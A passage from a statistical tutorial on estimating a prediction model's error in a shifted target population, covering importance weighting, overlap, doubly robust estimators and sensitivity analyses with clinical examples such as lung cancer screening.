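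Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0, which removes the weighting, and 1, which keeps the full weights. Taking the square root of the weights raises the effective sample size from 55 to 541 but halves the estimate. Sugiyama and colleagues used their weighted cross-validation to choose the power.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a regression with the weights raised to each of eleven powers from 0 to 1, then average the fits using shares chosen from the data. In one test, they used small samples of American births in 2016 to predict the birth weights of babies born in 2024. With 200 births, the averaged model's error was on average 0.0005 square kilograms above that of the best method in the same run, compared with 0.0009 for the unweighted regression and 0.0010 for the fully weighted one. Capping the weights at their 90th percentile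 gave almost the same result as full weights. Full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size they tried, from 50 to 200.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when a model has the right form, a version of their fitting method relies almost entirely on powers of the weights close to 0, which make the weights nearly equal. That result applies to fitting the model, but estimating its error in the target population still requires the full weights, because flattened weights estimate the error in a population somewhere between the source and the target.

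### Changing the question

The analyst can also restrict the target to the part that the source covers. If the source has no older patients, the developers can report an MSE of 4 for the second hospital's younger patients and say that they have no estimate for the older 60%. That doesn't settle whether the hospital should adopt the model for everyone.

If the loss has a maximum, the error in the covered part of the target population sets both a lower and an upper limit on the error in the whole. Suppose a yes/no model misclassifies 10% of younger patients, who make up 40% of the second hospital's patients. Its error rate for the older patients lies between 0 and 100%, so it misclassifies between 4% and 64% of all the hospital's patients. Squared error for length of stay has no natural maximum, so the covered part gives only a lower limit of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is one of the two wrong estimates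 above.

### More covariates, less overlap

Overlap is easy to check with two age groups. Real analyses need more covariates to make conditional independence plausible, but each added covariate also makes it easier to tell the source from the target. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for comparisons of treated and untreated patients, and the same mathematics applies to two populations.

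Suppose the covariates are independent yes/no features, each with a yes for half of the source cases and 70% of the target cases. One feature gives ρ = 0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 1.16, and each further feature multiplies ρ by 1.16.

| Number of features | ρ | Effective size of 1,000 source cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 862 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 476 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 227 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 51 |

No single feature differs greatly between the populations, but with 20 such features ρ is about as large as in the sample with 20 older patients. With 100 features, ρ is about 2.8 million.

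Chatterjee and Diaconis show that ρ can greatly exaggerate the sample needed. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ideal weight among target cases. If those logarithms cluster around their average, a sample of about e raised to the divergence is necessary and sufficient. For 100 features this is about 3,700 cases, though the theorem leaves a margin of roughly a factor of 50 in either direction. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two measures differ because a few very large weights can dominate ρ, whereas taking logarithms dampens them. Sanz-Alonso's *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives lower limits on the sample size from both measures. By either measure, the required sample grows exponentially with the number of independent features that differ.

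A single continuous covariate can be enough to let a few source cases dominate the estimate. Cortes and colleagues take a covariate that is normal with mean 0 in both populations but has a standard deviation of 1 in the source and 10 in the target. In a sample of m source cases, the most extreme has a weight of the order of m^0.99, so a few cases outweigh the rest however large m is. For normal distributions, the weights have a finite variance only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a simulation, they trained a classifier with weights. It learned quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but at 0.3 times its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases.

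When there are many covariates, restricting the target can also discard many cases. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if we keep only cases whose probability of belonging to one group lies between some small number η and 1 − η, the share kept is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier for telling the groups apart, divided by η. If that classifier is wrong for 2% of cases when separating source from target, at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 20% have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information from the covariates instead of removing cases. For a transported error, this would mean dropping covariates that distinguish the populations but are unrelated to the model's errors.

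### Weighting on a few chosen features

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to models that classify text and images, where the raw inputs have thousands of dimensions. The user writes a handful of yes/no functions, called slicing functions, that describe how the populations might differ. For example, one function could check whether a sentence contains the word "not". The weights depend only on these functions' outputs.

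Weighting on slices can work because the weights only need to include prediction error modifiers whose distribution differs between the populations. Suppose an irrelevant property takes values between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Weighting on every property then gives an estimated error of zero, because no source case resembles any target case. Weighting on the relevant properties alone gives the right answer. Slices don't help if a relevant property has no overlap between the populations. Mandoline assumes this overlap exists, so a slice for "older" would not have helped the developers who had no older patients.

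The method uses half of the labelled source cases to learn the weights and the other half to evaluate the model. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term for each slice and one for each pair of slices that the user marks as related. The method chooses the terms that make the weighted source most closely resemble the target. Users can also enter how often they think each slicing function is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimate's error with three parts: a bias from relevant differences that the slices miss, a bias from wrong beliefs about the slices' accuracy, and a random error that grows with the largest weight and shrinks as the sample grows.

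The baseline uses ordinary weights from a classifier trained on the model's input features. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | No weights | Weights from all features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces, 1% blurry in the source and 30% in the target | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, with a different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
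| Pairs of sentences, from one genre to several | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the first two tests, the researchers created the shift along the same properties they then used as slices. This is the most favourable case for the method, yet ordinary weights did better on the comments. The photo test also shows that weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even with a good slice. With 1% blurry photos in the source and 30% in the target, ρ is about 9.5, so every thousand source photos give an effective sample size of about 105.

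The third test is harder because the two collections of sentence pairs differ in many ways. The slices were the class the model predicted and how uncertain the model was. Across eight models, Mandoline's worst error was 5.9 points, compared with at least 14.6 for every alternative. In another test, the target was sentence pairs designed to fool models that rely on shared words, and the choice of slices mattered far more than the choice of method. A single slice for shared words left an error of 16.9 points. More slices reduced it to 5.9, and adding the output of a classifier trained to separate source from target reduced it to 0.6. That classifier's weights alone had an error of 1.2. The researchers had moved 1% of the difficult pairs, with their labels, into the source, so there was some overlap to exploit.

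Some later work avoids weights. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) learns a threshold on the model's confidence from source data and estimates target accuracy as the share of target cases above that threshold. In its tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method needs no density ratio, so extreme weights can't arise, but it assumes that confidence indicates correctness about as well in the target as in the source.

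*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* still lists weighting on slices among current methods. Its experiment tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, scored by F1, which combines missed cancellations and false alarms. When customers really became less active, the weighted estimate of F1 was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a data fault set half the customers' recorded activity to zero, weighting treated active customers with missing records as inactive, and the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

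## What if the model behind the weights is wrong?

Thin overlap makes an estimate unreliable even when every weight is correct. In practice the correct weights are unknown and have to be estimated with a membership model. If that model has the wrong form, the weighted error is biased even when conditional independence and positivity hold.

Suppose the second hospital is near a university and a retirement village, so it admits many young adults and many old people. Patients at both hospitals fall into three groups, aged about 30, 50 and 70.

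| Age | Source test sample | Target sample | Model's MSE | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 250 | 400 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 200 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 250 | 400 | 20 | 1.6 |

The correct weights give the true target MSE, 13.6. Suppose the analyst instead fits a logistic regression with a single term for age. In this model, the log odds of belonging to the source must follow a straight line as age increases. The real log odds rise and then fall, and because the pattern is symmetrical, the best-fitting line is flat. Every patient gets a probability of one half and a weight of 1, so the estimate is just the ordinary test error, 10.0. With a larger sample, the estimate would still be close to 10.0, and the analyst would be more confident in it.

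Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter most for the source cases with the largest weights. If the true probability is 0.50 and the model gives 0.52, the weight falls from 1 to 0.92. If the true probability is 0.05 and the model gives 0.03, the weight rises from 19 to 32. A classifier can separate the two samples well overall and still estimate these low probabilities badly.

### Comparing the weighted covariates

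Correct weights make the source resemble the target in every covariate, and an analyst can check this without outcome data by comparing each covariate's weighted average in the source with its average in the target. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the covariate's standard deviation. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, a study of patients with septic shock, counts absolute differences below 0.10 as good balance. That study used weights to make patients treated at different speeds comparable, but the same check applies to a source and a target.

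In the example, the average age is 50 in both samples, so the standardised difference for age is zero even though the estimate is 3.6 too low. The problem shows up in the share of patients in each age group, where the standardised differences are 0.32, 0.66 and 0.32, and in the standard deviation of age, which is 14 years in the weighted source and 18 in the target. It is therefore worth comparing squares of the covariates and combinations of them, such as the share of patients who are both old and living alone, as well as the averages.

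Calibration weighting uses this check to choose the weights. The analyst searches directly for weights that make chosen source averages equal to the target's, without modelling membership. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* lists calibration weighting among the common approaches. Because the chosen averages match by construction, the match is not evidence that the weights are right. If the analyst calibrates on average age alone, equal weights already meet the requirement and the estimate stays at 10.0. Calibrating on the shares of the three age groups gives 13.6.

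This approach has a practical advantage when the only description of the target is a published table of averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* points out that without individual target records, an analyst cannot compute the usual weights or a fitted model's average prediction over the target cases.

### Predicting the loss instead

The weights are not the only way to use the target's covariates. Morrison and colleagues call their estimator without weights, mentioned earlier, the *conditional loss estimator*. It averages a fitted loss model's predictions over the target cases:

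estimated target error = (1 / n₀) × Σ m̂(Xᵢ), summed over the target cases

m̂(X) is the fitted version of m₁(X), the expected source loss given the covariates. If the analyst used the average loss in each age group, m̂ would be 12, 4 and 20, and the estimate would be 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.6. With group averages, loss modelling and weighting always give the same number. They differ once the models have to smooth over many covariate patterns.

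For a yes/no outcome, the analyst can model the outcome's probability q(X) in the source and work out the expected Brier loss from it:

m̂(X) = q̂(X) × (1 − g(X))² + (1 − q̂(X)) × g(X)²

Using the prediction model g itself as q̂ would be a mistake, because that assumes the model under test is right. In the earlier example, with a true risk of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.2, the expected loss was 0.22, but setting q̂ to 0.2 would give 0.16.

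The loss model can also have the wrong form. In the example, a straight line in age fitted to the source losses predicts losses of 6, 10 and 14. These predictions average 10.0 over the target, the same wrong answer as the flat weights give.

Because the source has outcomes, an analyst can test a loss model on source cases not used to fit it. But that test mostly covers the kinds of patient common in the source, while the estimate depends on the kinds common in the target. A loss model also extrapolates without warning. If no source patient is over 60, a regression on age still produces a predicted loss for a patient of 80.

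### Combining the two models

The doubly robust estimator of Morrison and colleagues uses both models:

estimated target error = (1 / n₀) × { Σ m̂(Xᵢ) over the target cases + Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) × [ L(Yᵢ, g(Xᵢ)) − m̂(Xᵢ) ] over the source test cases }

The first sum is the conditional loss estimator. In the second sum, the square brackets contain each source case's actual loss minus the loss model's prediction, and ŵ(Xᵢ) weights these differences so that each kind of case counts as much as it does in the target. If the loss model's predictions are too low for the kinds of patient who are common in the target, the second sum raises the estimate.

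If the loss model is right, its residuals average zero for every covariate pattern in the source. Multiplying them by the wrong weights still gives an average of zero, and the first sum is already correct.

Now suppose that the weights are right and the loss model is wrong. We can put the same terms in a different order:

Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) L(Yᵢ, g(Xᵢ)) over the source + { Σ m̂(Xᵢ) over the target − Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) m̂(Xᵢ) over the source }

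The first sum, divided by n₀, is the plain weighted estimate, which is correct. The braces contain the total of m̂ over the target minus its weighted total over the source. This difference is zero on average because the right weights make the source match the target for any function of the covariates, even a bad prediction of the loss.

In the example, with the correct weights and the straight-line loss model, the first sum contributes 10.0 and the correction is

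0.25 × 1.6 × (12 − 6) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (4 − 10) + 0.25 × 1.6 × (20 − 14) = 2.4 − 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6

which brings the estimate to 13.6. The four combinations give:

| | Loss model right | Loss model a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weights right | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Weights all equal to 1 | 13.6 | 10.0 |

When both models are wrong here, the correction is 1.5 − 3 + 1.5 = 0, and the estimator does no better than either model alone.

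In a nested design, the source cases are part of the target population. The estimator that Steingrimsson and colleagues give for this design therefore averages the observed losses of the source cases and the predicted losses of everyone else, then adds the same kind of correction.

### Why the two errors multiply

With enough data, the doubly robust estimate misses the target error by

bias = average over the target of [ relative error of the weight × (true expected loss − predicted loss) ]

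For patients aged 30 and 70, who make up 80% of the target, the flat weights are 37.5% too small and the predicted loss is 6 too low. For those aged 50, the weights are 150% too large and the predicted loss is 6 too high. The bias is therefore 0.8 × (−0.375 × 6) + 0.2 × (1.5 × −6) = −3.6, as in the table. The bias is zero if either the weights or the predicted losses are correct everywhere. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is much smaller than either error, so if each is off by 10%, the estimate is off by roughly 1%.

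No model of real data is exactly right, and the errors of flexible machine-learning models shrink slowly as the sample grows. The random error in an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is 1% at 10,000 cases in suitable units. A flexible model's error might shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/4), which is 10% at 10,000 cases and about 3% at a million. If an estimator relies on one such model, its bias can shrink just as slowly. The bias could then be ten times the random error at 10,000 cases and about 32 times at a million, so a confidence interval that allowed only for random error would almost always miss the true value.

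The product of two errors that each shrink like n^(−1/4) shrinks like 1/√n. If both models' errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), the bias becomes negligible next to the random error and the usual confidence interval is valid in large samples. Morrison and colleagues prove this for the doubly robust estimate of a model's error. Lee and Ma prove a related result for fitting a model to the target. Their finite-sample bound on the fitted model's excess error depends on the product of the two preliminary models' error rates, however those models were obtained.

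The correction can fail when the same cases are used to fit the models and to compute it. A very flexible loss model can fit the losses on those cases almost exactly, so its misses and the correction are close to zero even if it predicts losses badly for other cases. The usual remedy is sample splitting. The analyst fits both models on one half of the evaluation data and computes the two sums on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results, so every miss comes from a case that was not used to fit the loss model that produced it. This split is in addition to the one that separates the evaluation cases from those used to fit g. Instead of splitting the sample, the large-sample proof by Morrison and colleagues relies on the Donsker condition, a technical condition that limits how flexible the two models can be.

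Wang and colleagues build the same protection into the weights for a model that identifies rheumatoid arthritis from health records. Confirming a diagnosis requires reading the patient's chart, so few source patients have a confirmed diagnosis. The method gives every patient a membership score and a disease score. It re-estimates the probability of belonging to the source among patients with similar scores on both, and uses the resulting weights to estimate how common the disease is at each level of the model's prediction. The estimates of accuracy are consistent if either the membership model or the disease model is right. Because membership doesn't depend on the diagnosis, the many source patients without a confirmed diagnosis can still help to estimate the weights.

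### The estimators on simulated data

Morrison and colleagues tested their estimators in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 observations, ten covariates and a yes/no outcome. They estimated a prediction model's Brier score in the target population, where its true value was about 0.26. The wrong versions of the membership and outcome models were logistic regressions that left out the squared terms of the covariates.

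| Estimator | Models behind it | Average estimate | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error, no correction | none | 0.228 | −12% |
| Weighting | right | 0.260 | +0.07% |
| Weighting | wrong | 0.252 | −2.9% |
| Loss modelling | right | 0.260 | +0.08% |
| Loss modelling | wrong | 0.235 | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust | only the membership model wrong | 0.260 | +0.05% |
| Doubly robust | only the outcome model wrong | 0.259 | −0.15% |
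| Doubly robust | both wrong | 0.243 | −6.4% |
| Doubly robust | both flexible | 0.257 | −1.1% |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was worse than the estimate from weighting alone with the same wrong membership model, which was off by only 2.9%. Adding a bad loss model to mediocre weights can therefore increase the error. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Marginal Cumulative Incidence Curves for Competing Risk Analysis*, which compares treatments, found that its doubly robust estimator performed about as well as weighting or outcome modelling alone when both models were wrong.

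The flexible models in the last row were generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each covariate instead of a straight line. They did well without being given the squared terms, but such models fit squared terms easily. With only a separate curve for each covariate, they would miss an interaction, such as an effect of smoking that grows with age. The flexible version's estimates also varied from run to run by about six times their average bias, so random error would be the larger problem in any one dataset.

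### Lung cancer screening

The method's main application to real data is the lung cancer model introduced earlier. Morrison and colleagues first posted this work in 2022 and published the final version in the *Canadian Journal of Statistics* in December 2024. The prediction model is a logistic regression on age, body mass index, race, education, personal history of cancer, whether the person still smokes, how much and for how long they have smoked, and how long ago they quit. The researchers fitted the model on half of the 25,825 trial participants and used the other half as the source test sample. The target sample was the 189 eligible respondents in the 2009–2010 round of NHANES.

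The two samples differ a lot on some of these predictors:

| | Trial | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 6.3% | 36.2% |
| College graduate | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| Personal history of cancer | 4.1% | 22.3% |
| Current smoker | 48.4% | 62.4% |
| Average years of smoking | 39.8 | 42.1 |

The fivefold difference in cancer history is suspicious because it may reflect the trial's admission rules or how each study asked the question. The membership model treats it as a real difference either way. The gaps in education and cancer history also produce large weights. If the two were unrelated in both samples, a participant with no high school diploma and a history of cancer would have an ideal weight of about 31 from those two facts alone, and the test half of the source sample would contain only about 33 such people.

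A respondent's survey weight is roughly the number of Americans they represent. Morrison and colleagues used these weights to fit the membership model and to average the predicted losses, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 189. Each trial participant had a weight of one. The loss model needed no adjustment because it uses only trial data. NHANES draws its respondents in clusters, and people in the same cluster tend to be alike, so the researchers estimated standard errors from 1,000 bootstrap samples drawn following the survey's design.

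| Estimator | Brier score in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Loss modelling | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates are substantially higher than the source-only estimate, so the model's error is likely to be higher among eligible Americans than among the trial's participants. Part of the increase is probably due to a higher risk of lung cancer in the target population, where people have smoked for longer and more of them still smoke. For a rare outcome, the Brier score depends mostly on how common the outcome is. For example, if 5.2% of people developed lung cancer, a model that gave everyone a risk of 5.2% would score 0.049.

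The weighting estimator's standard error is 12% larger than the doubly robust estimator's and 53% larger than the loss-modelling estimator's. A 95% interval around the doubly robust estimate runs from about 0.036 to 0.062, which is wide for a score of this size.

The agreement between the estimates is only mild evidence that the models behind them are right. The membership model and the loss model were both logistic regressions without curves or interactions, so they could miss the same features of the data. In the example with three age groups, the straight-line membership model and the straight-line loss model both give the same wrong estimate, 10.0.

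### A split with known answers

Since NHANES has no diagnoses, the researchers ran a second test in which they knew the target's outcomes. They took only the trial's CT arm, changed the outcome to whether a person's first scan was positive (27.4% were), and artificially split the participants into a source and a target 1,000 times. They could then measure the model's Brier score in the artificial target directly.

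When people were assigned by coin toss, all four estimators were essentially unbiased and equally precise. When assignment depended on the covariates, the directly measured score was 0.179. The source-only estimate was too high by 0.019, or 11%, while the corrected estimates were all within 0.0015 of the measured score on average.

Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were less precise than the source-only estimate, with bootstrap standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.021, compared with 0.002. A user with only one such dataset would typically have been a little further from the truth with either method than with no correction. Loss modelling had the smallest standard deviation of the three corrections. The assignment depended on the covariates through a logistic regression of the same form as the membership model the researchers fitted, so this test could not show what happens when that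 model is wrong.

The choice between the estimators therefore depends on which model an analyst trusts. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Marginal Cumulative Incidence Curves* recommends outcome modelling for researchers who are confident in their outcome model, because it is more precise and handles limited overlap better. It recommends the doubly robust method for those who are unsure which model is right.

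### When conditional independence fails

As the example of unequal variances showed, double robustness does not help when the outcome's distribution given the covariates differs between the populations.

The lung cancer study may fail in this way. Its outcomes come from people who were offered CT scans, and scans find some cancers that doctors would otherwise diagnose later or never. Unscreened Americans with the same covariates would probably receive fewer diagnoses within six years. The estimate of 0.049 is therefore best read as the model's error if eligible Americans were screened as the trial's participants were.

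*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about training language models. A doubly robust loss that adjusts only for what the model can observe may misrepresent performance in the target population if the populations also differ in other ways.

In their sensitivity analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues treat the doubly robust estimator as one of a family of estimators, each of which assumes a particular size of departure from conditional independence. The doubly robust estimator assumes no departure.

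## How far off can the estimate be if the outcome still depends on the population?

An analyst can't check conditional independence without outcomes from the target population, but can assume that it fails by a given amount and recompute the target error. Repeating this for a range of amounts is called a *sensitivity analysis*. It gives a range of estimates and shows how large the failure would have to be to reverse a decision.

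### Tilting the outcome distribution

In the sensitivity analysis mentioned earlier, Steingrimsson and colleagues describe the failure with a single number, η (eta). They assume that, for every covariate pattern x,

f(y | x, S = 0) = exp(η q(y)) × f(y | x, S = 1) / E[ exp(η q(Y)) | X = x, S = 1 ]

This is an *exponential tilt*. The function q is fixed and increasing, for example q(y) = y, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If η is 0, conditional independence holds. If η is positive, high outcomes are more common in the target than among similar cases in the source.

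For a yes/no outcome, exp(η) is an odds ratio. Suppose an older patient at the developers' hospital has a 0.3 risk of dying, or odds of 3 to 7. If exp(η) is 2, a similar patient at the second hospital has odds of 6 to 7, or a risk of about 0.46.

The tilt also describes selection that depends on the outcome, because by Bayes' rule the log odds of belonging to the target are a function of the covariates plus η q(y). In the earlier cohort, where researchers traced only half of those who died, an odds ratio of 2 corrects the 18% death rate among the traced patients to the true 30%.

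For a given η, the target error is

target error(η) = E[ E[ L exp(η q(Y)) | X, S = 1 ] / E[ exp(η q(Y)) | X, S = 1 ] | S = 0 ]

The inner ratio is the average source loss for a covariate pattern, with each case counted exp(η q(Y)) times. For a yes/no outcome with source risk r(X), it becomes

expected loss at X = [ exp(η) r(X) L(1, g(X)) + (1 − r(X)) L(0, g(X)) ] / [ exp(η) r(X) + 1 − r(X) ]

Suppose 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones die at the developers' hospital, and the model predicts risks of 0.1 and 0.2. With the second hospital's 40:60 mix of ages, the formula gives:

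| Odds ratio, exp(η) | Risk, younger | Risk, older | Death rate in the target | Brier score in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 18% | 13% | 0.108 |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 22% | 0.168 |
| 2 | 18% | 46% | 35% | 0.252 |

If the second hospital accepts only models with a Brier score below 0.20, it would accept this one, whose estimated score is 0.168. The score reaches 0.20 at an odds ratio of about 1.33, so the decision would change only if patients there had odds of dying at least about a third higher than similar patients at the first hospital.

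In a nested design, the target population includes the source cases, whose losses are known, so Steingrimsson and colleagues tilt only the losses of people without outcomes.

When η is 0, the estimator Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend is the doubly robust estimator of the previous section. For other values of η, it loses part of that robustness because its weights include the denominator of the tilt, which the analyst must compute from an outcome model. For a yes/no outcome, the estimator is therefore consistent if the outcome model is right, even if the membership model is wrong, but a right membership model can't make up for a wrong outcome model. They also give a version that restores double robustness, but it requires a simple parametric model of selection and so rules out flexible machine-learning methods.

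### Choosing η from the target's outcome rate

η can't be estimated from the data, but people often know roughly how common the outcome is in the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues search for the η that makes the average tilted risk over the target cases equal that rate. If the second hospital's annual report gives a death rate of 35%, the table above implies an odds ratio of 2 and a Brier score of 0.252.

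This relies on the odds ratio being the same for every kind of patient, and a single overall rate isn't enough to check that. If only the older patients had a higher risk, a 35% overall death rate would put their risk at 52% and the Brier score at 0.246. If only the younger patients did, their risk would be 42.5% and the score 0.272. In this example the overall rate still narrows the score to a fairly small range.

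With several source studies, an analyst can test a little more. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* gives each study its own tilt. After tilting, all the studies should imply the same outcome distribution in the target, and the source outcomes are enough to check this. If they disagree, at least one tilt is wrong, but the analyst can't tell which from this test. The studies may also agree and all be wrong about the target.

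### The coronary surgery study

Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrated the method on the Coronary Artery Surgery Study. The source was 430 surgical patients who had declined the trial, and the target was the trial's 337 surgical patients. The researchers used about half of the source patients to fit a logistic regression predicting death within ten years, and the rest, about 215 people, to estimate the model's Brier score in the target.

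Among the patients who declined the trial, 18.6% died within ten years. The researchers considered target rates from half to double that figure (9.3% to 37.2%), which correspond to η from −0.95 to 1.25, or odds ratios from about 0.4 to 3.5. Over these values, the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Replacing the logistic regressions behind the estimator with more flexible models gave similar results.

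Most of this range reflects the assumed death rate rather than anything particular to the model. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.186 would have a Brier score of 0.093 at the lowest rate and 0.268 at the highest. The range from half to double was a convention, and a better-informed range would give narrower limits. The trial's patients had somewhat less severe disease than those who declined. For example, 61% had disease in the vessels nearest the heart, compared with 74% of those who declined. The estimator already accounts for this measured covariate, so η covers only the differences that remain.

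The study enrolled patients from 1975 to 1979 and followed them until 1996, according to *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*. Ten-year outcomes therefore exist for the trial's patients too, and could be used to find where in the range the true score lies. In the journal version, Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to lung cancer screening.

### Letting the shift differ between patients

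A single η moves every patient's risk in the same direction. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead lets the log odds of survival shift up or down by a different amount for each kind of patient, by at most γ (gamma). If γ is 0.2, the target's odds can be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22 times the source's. This gives an interval of possible values instead of a single estimate.

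Suppose we want to know which of two models will have the lower Brier score in a new hospital. For older patients, one model predicts a 0.2 risk of death and a rival predicts 0.3, and the risk in the source population is 0.3. With γ = 0.2, the target risk lies between 0.26 and 0.34. The first model's Brier score for these patients is then between 0.196 and 0.246, and the rival's is between 0.194 and 0.227. The rival has the lower score throughout the range of target risks, even though the intervals overlap, because both models are scored on the same patients with the same risk. Its score is lower by 0.002 at a risk of 0.26 and by 0.019 at 0.34. Subtracting the separate intervals would wrongly combine one model's score at a risk of 0.26 with the other's at 0.34.

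Choi and colleagues tested this on three pairs of patient groups whose later outcomes they had set aside: breast cancer patients in Rotterdam and in a German study, earlier and later patients in Rotterdam, and two successive trials in a childhood kidney cancer. Their intervals for the difference also allow for sampling error, and no model is chosen when the interval includes zero. They split each dataset at random 100 times, with γ = 0.2. In 29%, 11% and 8% of splits respectively, only the direct comparison supported the newer model. When the method chose a model, the choice never contradicted the estimate from the later outcomes. In simulations, the intervals were too narrow when follow-up was short. When 70% of source patients dropped out of observation, nominal 95% intervals covered the true range only 79% to 86% of the time.

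### What the tilt cannot represent

For a given kind of patient, the risk determines the distribution of a yes/no outcome, so a shift in the odds can describe any difference between the populations. For length of stay, no tilt of this form can describe the difference between two hospitals with the same average stay but different variances.

Suppose that stays are normally distributed and q(y) = y. Multiplying the normal density by exp(ηy) and completing the square gives another normal density:

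N(μ, σ²) becomes N(μ + ησ², σ²)

The mean moves by ησ² and the variance doesn't change. In the running example, the older patients' outcomes have a variance of 12, so if η is 1/12, their mean rises from 10 days to 11. The younger patients' mean rises from 4 to 4.25. The estimated target MSE rises from 11.2 to 14.0, entirely because the model's predictions are further from the means.

With other distributions, the tilt can change the variance, but any η other than 0 also changes the average outcome. This is because q is increasing, so a positive η moves probability from low outcomes to high ones and a negative η does the reverse.

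This can make a sensitivity analysis falsely reassuring. When the second hospital's variances are twice as large, the true MSE is 19.6. The tilted estimate reaches 19.6 only at η = 0.19, which implies an average stay of 9.2 days at the second hospital. If the hospital reports its real average, 7.6 days, the calibration step returns η = 0 and an MSE of 11.2. If the variances were halved instead, the true MSE would be 7.0, but no η brings the estimate below 9.3.

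The simulations described earlier have the same gap. Ulichney and Coston make the populations differ by shifting the target's average outcome, and they keep the variance of the noise fixed.

### Multiplying the variance

The simplest remedy is to vary the variance directly. Suppose the target's conditional variance is k times the source's for every kind of patient, while the averages agree. Then

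target MSE = E[ (μ(X) − g(X))² | S = 0 ] + k × E[ σ₁²(X) | S = 0 ]

In the running example, the source variances average 8.4 over the target's patients, as before, and the squared gaps average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. The target MSE is therefore 2.8 + 8.4k. The second hospital rejects any model with an MSE above 8, so this one would pass only if k were below about 0.62.

Estimating the source variance requires a model of the average outcome. Any pattern that model misses counts as variance and exaggerates the effect of k. A rough limit on the target MSE requires no such model. Because the variance part can't exceed the whole weighted MSE, the target MSE lies between 11.2 and 11.2k when k is above 1.

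The multiplier can be combined with a shift in the average. For treatment effects, *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) likewise specifies the difference between populations directly, instead of explaining it through an unmeasured covariate. Suppose that patients of each age stay d days longer at the second hospital:

| Difference in average stay, d | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
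|---|---|---|---|
| −1 day | 6.4 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| 0 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| +1 day | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

For this model, doubling the variance matters far more than a day's difference in the average.

A published standard deviation can fix k, just as a published death rate fixes η. The second hospital's standard deviation of 5.0 days corresponds to k = 2. Without such a figure, an analyst who has outcomes from several hospitals can compare their conditional variances and use the range of ratios. Using one k for everyone is also an assumption. With separate multipliers, k₁ for younger patients and k₂ for older ones, the MSE is 2.8 + 1.2k₁ + 7.2k₂, so an error in k₂ changes the MSE six times as much as an equal error in k₁. In some cases a multiplier is the wrong form. In the earlier blood pressure example, taking one reading instead of three adds the same 60 to every patient's variance.

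### Labelling a few target cases

The most reliable way to learn η or k is to obtain outcomes for some target cases. Suppose the second hospital follows a random sample of 200 of its patients until discharge, 80 younger and 120 older. The analyst can then test the two parts of the assumption separately.

The analyst tests the averages by comparing the mean stay at each age with the source's. For the 120 older patients, the standard error of the mean is about 0.45 days, so the comparison would usually detect a difference of one day. The analyst tests the variances by comparing the scatter around those means with the source's. If the older patients' variance at the second hospital is 24, a 95% interval from 120 patients runs from about 19 to 31, well above the source's 12. With 30 patients it would run from about 15 to 43, only just above 12. Real stays are skewed, so the intervals would be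 wider.

If the tests show that the averages differ, someone can adjust the model's predictions for the new hospital. If only the variances differ, the predictions are as close to the averages as before, and the extra error will remain unless the hospital finds covariates that explain it.

The 200 patients also give a direct estimate of the MSE. It would be 19.6 on average, with a standard error of 2.3, which is small enough to show that 11.2 is wrong.

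The sample has to be random. If the hospital used the first 200 patients discharged, it would select short stays, and its estimates of both the average and the variance would be too low.

### Adding predicted losses for the other cases

The hospital still has 800 patients whose stays it doesn't know. *Prediction-powered inference*, which dates from 2023, uses predictions for such cases to make the estimate from the labelled ones more precise. For a model's error, it takes the form

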